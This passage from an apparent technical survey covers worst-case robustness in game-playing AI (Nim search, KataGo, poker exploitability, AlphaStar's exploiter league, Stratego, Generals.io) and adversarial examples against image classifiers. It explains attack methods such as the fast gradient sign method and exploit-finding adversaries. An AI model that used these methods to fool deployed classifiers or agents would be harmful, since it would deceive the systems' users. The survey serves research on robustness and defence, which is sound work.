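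The Nim agents show how much the policy's confidence matters. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to take the whole heap of ten. The policy preferred a losing move but gave it a probability of only 47.4%. The winning move received about three of the first 1,024 simulations, but more than half of the total by 65,536 simulations and 99.1% by 4.2 million.

With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the policy gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%. The only winning move, which takes seven counters from the heap of nine, received about one of 65,536 simulations and nine of 4.2 million. Only 2,880 positions can arise from this one, including itself, so a program that worked through them all and stored the results would have found the winning move with far less computation.

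The seven-heap agent had the opposite problem. At the starting position, its policy rated all 49 moves about equally and its value network rated every result as close to even, which gave the search almost nothing to work with. After 4.2 million simulations, two of the three winning moves had received only 1.15% and 0.65% of the total, less than an equal share. (Zhou and Riis list taking seven counters from the heap of nine as the third winning move, but by the nim-sum rule it should be taking three.)

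More search can make the result worse. When Husna and Müller increased KataGo's search from 100 to 102,400 visits, its success rate with its strong network rose and then began to fall. In one problem with four winning moves, KataGo began to choose one of them after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing move when it searched further. It had rated the winning and losing moves almost equally, so small changes in its estimates were enough to change its choice.

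## Poker, StarCraft and Stratego: training against the strongest opponent

KataGo's training rewards average results, and its developers dealt with the worst cases afterwards. Poker researchers have long aimed at the worst case directly by looking for a strategy that loses as little as possible to the strongest opponent. In one form of poker, they have come very close to finding it.

### Why no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy

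A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In two-player zero-sum games it has a special property, which follows from a theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928. If $u(\tau,\sigma)$ is again the opponent's average score, then

$$\min_{\sigma}\max_{\tau}u(\tau,\sigma)=\max_{\tau}\min_{\sigma}u(\tau,\sigma)=v^{*}.$$

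On the left, the player commits to a strategy $\sigma$ and the opponent picks the best reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. The order makes no difference if both sides can randomize their moves. In rock-paper-scissors without randomness, whoever commits first loses, but if a player commits to choosing each move with probability one third, the opponent gains no advantage from knowing it.

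A strategy that reaches the minimum on the left has zero exploitability, even if an opponent knows every probability in it and practices against it indefinitely.

This guarantee is purely defensive. Random play in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. The near-perfect Leduc poker player described earlier also won far less than a best response would have. However, Timbers and colleagues found that a similar strategy took 87% of the available winnings from a weak agent in the bluffing game Liar's Dice. The guarantee fails with three or more players, because two opponents can change their strategies at the same time.

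### Regret minimisation in rock-paper-scissors

Plain self-play can cycle through rock, paper and scissors without reaching an equilibrium, and whichever version the developers save will lose every game to an opponent who plays the move that beats it. *Regret minimisation* is a form of self-play that avoids this problem by keeping a record of all earlier rounds.

The *regret* for an action is how much more a player would have earned by choosing it in every round so far. If both players use the same strategy $\sigma_t$ in round $t$, the regret for action $a$ after $T$ rounds is

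$$R_T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(a,\sigma_t)-u(\sigma_t,\sigma_t)\big].$$

Under a rule called *regret matching*, the players choose each action with a probability proportional to its regret, and ignore actions whose regret is zero or negative. Suppose both begin with rock. The table lists rock, paper and scissors in that order:

| Round | Strategy in this round | Total regrets afterwards | Exploitability of this strategy | Exploitability of the average so far |
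|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −2, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | −1.5, −0.25, 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5, −1.25, 1.75 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, −2.25, 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.22, 0, 0.78 | 1.28, −2.81, 1.53 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

In round 1, paper would have earned one point more than rock, so both players switch to paper. After round 3, scissors would have earned as much in total as paper, so in round 4 they mix the two equally. The strategy in any one round can remain easy to beat, but the average strategy over all the rounds gradually improves.

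This happens because two copies of the same strategy always score zero against each other on average, so $u(\sigma_t,\sigma_t)=0$. The best reply to the average strategy $\bar\sigma_T$ therefore earns

$$\max_a u(a,\bar\sigma_T)=\frac{1}{T}\max_a R_T(a).$$

Regret matching guarantees that the largest regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the exploitability of the average strategy tends to zero.

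### Limit hold'em: a measured worst case

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The game has $3.19\times10^{14}$ decision points, each covering all the situations a player can't tell apart because the opponent's cards are hidden. Keeping a regret for every complete strategy would be impossible, since even Leduc poker, with 288 decision points, has more than $10^{86}$ deterministic strategies. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* instead keeps a regret for each action at each decision point. Together, these regrets limit the regret for any complete strategy.

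The researchers used a variant that resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that has done badly can be played again as soon as it proves useful. They ran 1,579 passes through the game on 200 computers, which took 68.5 days. The latest strategy was less exploitable than the average strategy, so they kept the latest one and named the program Cepheus.

Poker researchers measure losses in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. One player must bet the big blind before seeing any cards, and the other must bet half as much, so a player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb per hand. Against the best possible opponent, Cepheus loses an average of 0.986 mbb per hand. If they played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, Cepheus would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing ahead. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially" solved.

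They also measured earlier programs, both in matches against Cepheus and against a best response:

| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) | Loss to a best response (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135.4 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008, yet a best response would have won 235 mbb per hand from it, almost a third of what a player loses by folding every hand. Hyperborean 2009 did about as well as Polaris against Cepheus but was almost twice as exploitable. Its developers had solved the game in separate fragments, which let them model it in more detail but gave no guarantee about the worst case.

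### No-limit hold'em: equilibria of a simplified game

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, which raises the number of decision points to about $10^{160}$. The best programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition solved a much smaller game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. They then matched each real situation to the closest one in the smaller game, but an equilibrium of the smaller game carries no guarantees in the real one.

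To measure how exploitable poker programs are, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simple attacker called *local best response*. It has access to the program's strategy but not its cards. It starts by treating all the hands the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would take that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. On its turn, it picks the action that would win the most on average if nobody bet again afterwards. This is a legal way to play poker, so its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

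Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including the ones that came second and third in 2016. Each lost more than 3,180 mbb per hand to the attacker, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The top three programs of 2016 had finished within 24 mbb of each other, so their competition results did not reveal losses this large. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but was more exploitable.

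Most of the losses came from grouping hands together. A fifth program distinguished every hand, but its smaller game allowed only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Within that game, a true best response would win 90 mbb per hand from it, but an attacker using other bet sizes won 2,403.

The result depends heavily on how the attacker plays. Against Hyperborean 2013, the attacker won 5,062 mbb per hand when it waited until the last two betting rounds to bet, but only 619 when it could bet from the start, because it put in money too early. Against the fifth program, it lost 536 mbb per hand when it used only the four actions in that program's smaller game, even though a true best response would have made a profit.

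This makes it harder to interpret the result for DeepStack, a no-limit program that beat professional players. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that the attacker lost more than 350 mbb per hand to the program under a variety of settings. DeepStack clearly lacks the large, easily found weaknesses of the competition programs. But the result doesn't put an upper limit on its exploitability, because an attacker that looks further ahead might find weaknesses that this one missed.

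### Training an attacker

Local best response relies on knowledge of poker, so it can't test programs for other games. Timbers and colleagues replaced its fixed assumptions with a neural network and a tree search, both trained against the program under test. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where they could compute exploitability exactly, the trained attacker found between 93% and 97% of it in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

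In a version of hold'em with a few bet sizes, the trained attacker and local best response each missed weaknesses that the other found. The trained attacker won 99% of the maximum possible against a player that acts at random, while local best response won 65%. Against a player that always calls, local best response won 99% because its assumption about future betting was exactly right, and the trained attacker won 69%.

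Timbers and colleagues also attacked AlphaZero-style programs that they had trained themselves. In Go, the attacker learned to win no matter how much the program searched, though it took longer to find the weakness when the program searched more deeply. It exploited the scoring of dead stones, much as the passing attack on KataGo did two years later. In chess, the attacker beat an early version of the program but not versions with at least twice as much training. The researchers suspected that it had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against these later versions. The attacker's failure doesn't show that the later chess network played perfectly, since without search that network couldn't beat the program Stockfish at its weakest setting.

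### AlphaStar's league of exploiters

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its system for playing the video game StarCraft II, partly against opponents trained to exploit its weaknesses. In StarCraft II, two players build armies in real time, each sees only part of the map, and there are about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. The game is too large to store a regret value for every decision.

A simpler method, *fictitious self-play*, trains each new agent against an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges to an equilibrium if every new agent is an exact best response. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, changed the proportions so that agent $A$ meets an earlier agent $B$ with a probability proportional to

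$$\big(1-P[A\text{ beats }B]\big)^{p}.$$

Suppose $p=2$ and an agent beats three earlier agents in 99%, 90% and 50% of games. It then plays about 0.04%, 4% and 96% of its games against them. If it played every opponent equally often, one successful counter-strategy among hundreds of opponents would hardly affect training. Vinyals and colleagues point out that maximising the average win rate can produce strategies that are easy to exploit, and that their weighting brings training closer to optimising for the worst case.

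The league also includes agents trained only to exploit others. These agents don't need to defend well themselves. *Main exploiters* train against the main agents, and *league exploiters* look for strategies that beat every agent in the league. Both periodically restart from a network trained on human games, so that they search for new attacks. The main agents then train against the attacks the exploiters find.

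In smaller experiments, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824. But an Elo rating alone can miss weaknesses against particular opponents. Plain self-play reached 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and weighted past opponents, yet its lowest win rate against its own earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture.

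The final version of AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of the about 90,000 people actively playing ranked games on the European server. Up to 180 of them may have been better, so the result doesn't establish superhuman play. The games were also anonymous, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such games don't directly measure how well AlphaStar resists exploitation by someone who plays it repeatedly.

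The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which suggests that the main agents grew more robust. But the nine-round defender in Go also beat the adversaries it trained against, and a newly trained adversary still defeated it. The AlphaStar paper does not report a comparable test, with a new adversary trained against the finished, frozen agent.

OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, also trained partly against its past versions. It beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players, according to Vinyals and colleagues. We can't tell from that figure whether the few winners were lucky or had found a trick that works every time. If they had found a trick, other teams could copy it and win far more than 0.6% of the time.

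### Whether cycles disappear at the top

The case for relying on ratings is stronger if cycles between strategies disappear as players improve. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proposes that this happens in most games people enjoy. Weak players have few ways to beat each other, players of middling skill have many styles that counter one another, and among the best players the result depends mostly on skill. A diagram with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width would look like a spinning top.

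The ring attack on KataGo is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis. The adversary beats KataGo but plays at a beginner's level against ordinary opponents, so the cycle joins the top of the diagram to a point near the bottom. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that it describes the strategies people and programs normally use, and that nobody had played like the adversary before researchers trained it. But then the narrow top describes only the usual players, and a rating based on their games is weak evidence of how a program will do against an unusual one.

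The hypothesis must hold for perfect players, since nobody can beat them on average. It is unclear how close to perfect a program has to be before cycles stop mattering. The no-limit poker programs looked like a narrow top when they played each other, with margins of less than 24 mbb, but a very simple attacker still won thousands of mbb against them.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The most successful poker methods reason about every hand the opponent could hold. This is feasible with 1,326 possible hands, but not with the more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements in Stratego.

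DeepMind trained DeepNash to play Stratego through self-play designed to approach an equilibrium, without search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) claims that it plays at a human expert level, not a superhuman one, based on games against other programs and against people on the Gravon website. DeepNash ranked third on Gravon, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

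*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to treat this ranking with caution. Most strong players had already left Gravon. Those who remained didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and the losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

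Sokota and colleagues trained a stronger program, Ataraxos, for less than $8,000. During self-play, a penalty pulls its strategy towards random moves. The penalty starts strong and weakens as the updates become smaller, which damps the cycles that plain self-play can cause. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program stopped varying its play and often became easy to exploit.

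Its search has a similar safeguard, which keeps its moves close to those of the trained network. Without this safeguard, the program's Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it achieved without search. The search had found replies that worked well against the network's own play but badly against other opponents.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos's strategy would not change, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra $100 for each win. The match is a much better test of the worst case than anonymous games on a public server, and its result supports the claim that Ataraxos is superhuman.

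Sokota and colleagues evaluated Ataraxos through matches against people and other programs, not by training an attacker against it. These matches fall well short of an exploitability test, since the Go adversary needed about a million games to discover the ring attack. They have published their Stratego code, so other researchers could retrain the program and attack it.

### Generals.io

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, removed more of the specialized machinery. In Generals.io, two players expand armies across a partly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. Their agent trained only against its current self, with a bonus for varied play, for seven days on four graphics processors. For competition, they used a running average of the network's parameters, partly because they hoped it would retain skills against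 opponents that the latest version no longer met.

The evidence that the agent is superhuman comes from ratings and match records. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It also won 189 of 256 games against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as its best player ever. The network stayed the same throughout, so Mithraaaa had more opportunity to learn how it plays than Niemeijer had with Ataraxos. However, the total score doesn't show whether Mithraaaa's results improved with practice.

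Straka and colleagues cite a large study of smaller, standard benchmark games in which carefully tuned simple self-play methods matched or beat regret minimisation and other specialised approaches on exploitability. That makes it reasonable to hope for low exploitability in Generals.io and Stratego, but the results of the no-limit poker programs are a reason for caution, since those programs also came close to an equilibrium in a small game and lost heavily outside it.

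## Image classifiers and small changes to pixels

Researchers found a gap between average-case and worst-case performance in image classifiers about nine years before they found one in KataGo. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and returns a label such as "truck" or "ostrich". An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong label.

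### Human scores on ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known test, a program sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Robinson and Graham (2015) wrote in *Confusing Deep Convolution Networks by Relabelling* that networks had reached nearly human performance on such tests. By the end of that year, the best networks had lower error rates than the usual human benchmark of 5.1%, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among five guesses.

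That benchmark came from one person, who labelled 1,500 pictures after practising. The categories include more than 100 breeds of dog, so a network trained on over a million labelled photographs has an advantage unrelated to most everyday vision. The claim that classifiers are superhuman is therefore weaker than the same claim about KataGo, which beats people who specialise in Go. The test pictures also come from the same collection as the training pictures, so the score measures only average-case performance.

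### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes a classifier $f$ give a picture $x$ some chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values between 0 (darkest) and 1 (brightest). The exact minimum is hard to find when the classifier is a deep network, so the researchers used an approximate search. It found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. In one set of examples, the network AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average change to a pixel value was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

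Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than changes chosen to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a classifier still got about half of them right. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, but chosen for that classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Some of these changes also fooled other networks. A larger network misread 6.6% of the digits altered to fool a small one, and the small network misread 20.3% of those altered to fool the larger one. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

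### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues thought that adversarial examples lay in rare "pockets" that random sampling would almost never reach. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for a simpler cause, that networks behave too much like linear functions, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results.

Suppose a linear classifier has $n$ inputs with weights $w_i$ of average size $m$, and an attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker does best by raising every input that has a positive weight and lowering every input that has a negative one. All the effects then point the same way, and the output moves by

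$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon mn.$$

If the attacker instead raises or lowers each input by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel. If all the weights have the same size $m$, the random change typically moves the output by only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, and the chosen change moves it $\sqrt{n}$ times as far. For a colour picture of 224×224 pixels, which has $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ inputs, that factor is about 388.

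For example, suppose every weight is 0.01 in size and each input changes by one brightness step, 1/255. Random changes typically move the output by about 0.015, while the chosen change moves it by about 5.9. The ratio between these two movements is smaller when the weights differ in size, and is about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero.

Deep networks are not linear, but developers build them largely from linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated a network as if it were linear near each picture. They calculated the gradient of the loss $J$, which gives the direction in which each pixel should change to increase the error, and moved every pixel by the same amount in that direction:

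$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

This *fast gradient sign method* takes one step, whereas the earlier search took many. On handwritten digits, it made one type of deep network misread 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes, a quarter of the full brightness range, were visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

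Goodfellow and colleagues also found that if they kept moving a picture in the same direction, the wrong label usually persisted over a wide range. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) also points to broad directions. It reports that adding one fixed, nearly invisible pattern to natural pictures changes the label of most of them, and that the pattern also works on other networks.

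The calculation leaves out how far a picture is from the boundary between two labels. For a linear classifier whose label depends on whether $w^\top x$ is positive or negative, the change in each pixel must exceed

$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\sum_i|w_i|}$$

to reverse the label. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives a similar condition. If each added pixel also supplies some evidence for the right label, the top of this fraction grows as fast as the bottom, and a larger picture is no easier to attack. The factor of 388 therefore explains why a chosen change is so much stronger than noise, but not why pictures lie so close to the boundary. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers a rival explanation, in which the boundary separates the training pictures correctly but tilts so that it passes close to them.

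Networks are also less linear than the explanation assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an original picture and its altered version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network's output bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. This contradicts the strict form of the explanation, but a weaker form could still hold, because many small effects can still add up when the output bends along the way.

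### Useful patterns that people don't see

Neither the arithmetic nor the position of the boundary explains why training makes a network sensitive to these particular changes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of the changes alter patterns that do help predict the label.

They define a *feature* as any number $f(x)$ that one can compute from a picture, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if

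$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0.$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A *non-robust feature* helps a classifier predict the correct label, but small changes to the pixels can make it misleading. An example might be a faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats, which an attacker can add or erase without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards the network for using such a texture because doing so raises average accuracy.

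To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, they picked a class at random, altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned the picture to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. The new network could only have learned this from the small changes, though a little information might also have leaked from the visible shapes.

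To deal with the possible leak, the researchers ran a stricter version in which they gave every picture of a given class the same new label. All dogs might be labelled as cats, for example, and all cats as birds. A network that relied on visible shapes would then get almost every normal picture wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right.

Another experiment used a network trained to resist attacks to rebuild the training pictures, keeping only the features that network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a network with good accuracy both on normal pictures and under attack. The training method was the same as usual, so the vulnerability comes partly from the data.

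These experiments show that networks use non-robust features, but not that every adversarial example relies on them. Ilyas and colleagues cite examples constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that fool one network, but a new network learns nothing from training on them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are in general, arguing that a truly useful feature should also help a network trained without labels.

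### Storing more features than there are dimensions

A layer of a network represents a picture as a list of $d$ numbers, or a point in $d$-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. At most $d$ directions can be at right angles to each other, so a network that stores more than $d$ features must use overlapping directions for some of them, which is called *superposition*.

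Let feature $i$ have strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with every direction of length 1. When the network reads feature $j$, it gets

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features, and it is usually small because few features are active in any one picture. But an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05, and the attacker strengthens each by 0.1, feature $j$ appears to gain 0.5. Small changes add up here as they do in the linear explanation, but across features instead of pixels.

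In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition causes vulnerability and whether training against attacks reduces superposition. They used a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. When features are rarely active, they seldom interfere, so the network stores more of them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data with different levels of feature activity. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs.

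They then trained the toy networks on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs, which reduced superposition at a given level of activity. In the two networks they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the one trained without attacked inputs. So in the toy model, changing either superposition or vulnerability to attack changes the other.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they could test only whether changing its robustness changed its superposition. They compared versions that had received different amounts of training to resist attacks. To estimate superposition, they trained a second network to reconstruct each version's activations from a small number of features, and the reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions. This suggests that those versions had less superposition,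 but it doesn't show that superposition made the original network vulnerable. Training to resist attacks also discourages non-robust features, which could itself reduce superposition because the network would have fewer features to store.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, confirmed part of the mechanism in another toy network. They calculated the best attack in advance from the overlaps between features, and a standard search found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

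Stevinson and colleagues' evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. They narrowed the last layer of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and checked whether overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects, such as making a picture of a truck look less like a horse to the model. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, and that it may matter less in networks with spare capacity.

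### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

*Adversarial training* teaches a network on attacked pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the usual objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

For each picture $x$ with label $y$, the attacker picks the change $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$ that causes the greatest loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average of these losses over all pictures. Because the objective uses the worst change to each picture but still averages over pictures, a rare kind of picture can remain badly classified, just as rings did in KataGo's self-play.

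Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with *projected gradient descent*. In the standard CIFAR-10 setting, no pixel value may change by more than 8/255. The attack starts from a random change within this limit, then takes ten steps of 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss. After each step, it moves any pixel value that has exceeded the limit back to the limit. Each round of training therefore takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

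Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version of this training that needed less computation, using their one-step attack. The training reduced a digit classifier's error on attacked pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the test. Most random changes do little to mislead the network, so it learns little from them.

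### Robust accuracy in 2026

*Robust accuracy* is the share of pictures that a network still labels correctly under attack. The leaderboard RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and also records any stronger result that researchers report. The table gives the leading entries as of April 2026 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. The ImageNet figures are for one strong transformer, not the leader, and come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which tested publicly available networks on 1,000 pictures.

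| Benchmark | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy on normal pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.1% | 53.1% |

Progress on adversarial robustness has slowed. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. Bartoldson and colleagues added almost three points in 2024, and their network was still ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed the standings in June 2026. The leading CIFAR-100 entry dates from 2023.

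Both groups asked whether more computation would close the gap. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and fitted the loss to a formula. In its simplest form, for a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ pictures of perfect quality, it is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

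The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but the constant $E$ does not change. The researchers predict from this fit that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

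Part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark. Some attacks on a robust network change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score only about 90% on the attacked pictures. Removing 727 pictures with labels that no longer fit from the 10,000 in the test raised their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The estimate relied on three members of the research team, who looked only at the pictures that had fooled the network.

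The forecast extends a curve by a factor of about a billion and covers one family of networks and one training method. It suggests that scaling up current methods is impractical, but a better method could change the curve. A separate kind of evidence comes from theorems about when small adversarial changes must exist, such as those in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

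### What image attacks and Go attacks share

Both kinds of attack can transfer to systems the attacker never trained on. The ring adversary occasionally beat Leela Zero, and some of the digits that Szegedy and colleagues altered to fool one network also fooled another. Transfer can be much stronger. Kellin Pelrine beat several Go programs once he understood the method. In the toy networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% when patterns in the training data forced different networks to arrange their features in the same way. Similar training data may also explain why several Go programs misjudge rings, though no one has compared the programs' features to test this.

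Both Go programs and image classifiers can make these errors with high confidence. KataGo predicts an almost certain win until shortly before it loses the ring, and the digit classifier had 97.6% confidence in its wrong answers. Confidence is therefore a poor warning sign in these systems, though not in every design. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple network that responds only to inputs close to stored patterns. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered images, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%. Such networks generalise poorly, and the researchers couldn't train deeper versions well.

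Defences in both fields have looked weaker after testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a specific defence. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds a filtering step to an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10 it seemed to raise the leading network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the accuracy without the filter. RobustBench lists a similar fall on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%. Florian Tramèr and colleagues used new adaptive attacks to break several defences whose developers had already tried to test them this way.

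Adversarial training has held up better on images than in Go. The best reported attack against the leading CIFAR-10 network does no better than AutoAttack. One likely reason is that attacks on images take less computation to find. Image training creates a new attack on every picture with ten gradient steps, so a network trains against hundreds of millions of them. The nine-round Go defender trained against only nine adversaries because each took so much computation to produce.

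### Where the comparison with Go fails

Image researchers choose the set $S$, whereas in Go the rules fix it. If a network is trained only against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, its score is weak evidence of how well it handles rotated pictures or larger changes. The rules of Go also determine who has won, while the right label for an altered picture depends on human judgement, which is why some benchmark pictures turned out to be invalid. People don't notice the changes to the pixels, but they can see every stone in a ring attack, and even an amateur can recognise the danger.

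A classifier makes a single decision about a picture that the attacker controls completely, within the limit on $\delta$. A Go attacker controls only half of the moves, so the program has many chances to escape the attack and can search for them. An ordinary classifier has no comparable way to check its answer with more computation.

With images, accuracy might conflict with resistance to attacks, whereas playing Go well doesn't in principle. If a faint texture helps to identify cats, a network that ignores it loses some accuracy on normal pictures. The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 gets 93.68% of normal pictures right, while the best ordinary networks are close to 100%. To measure this loss, *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with the best ordinary ones.

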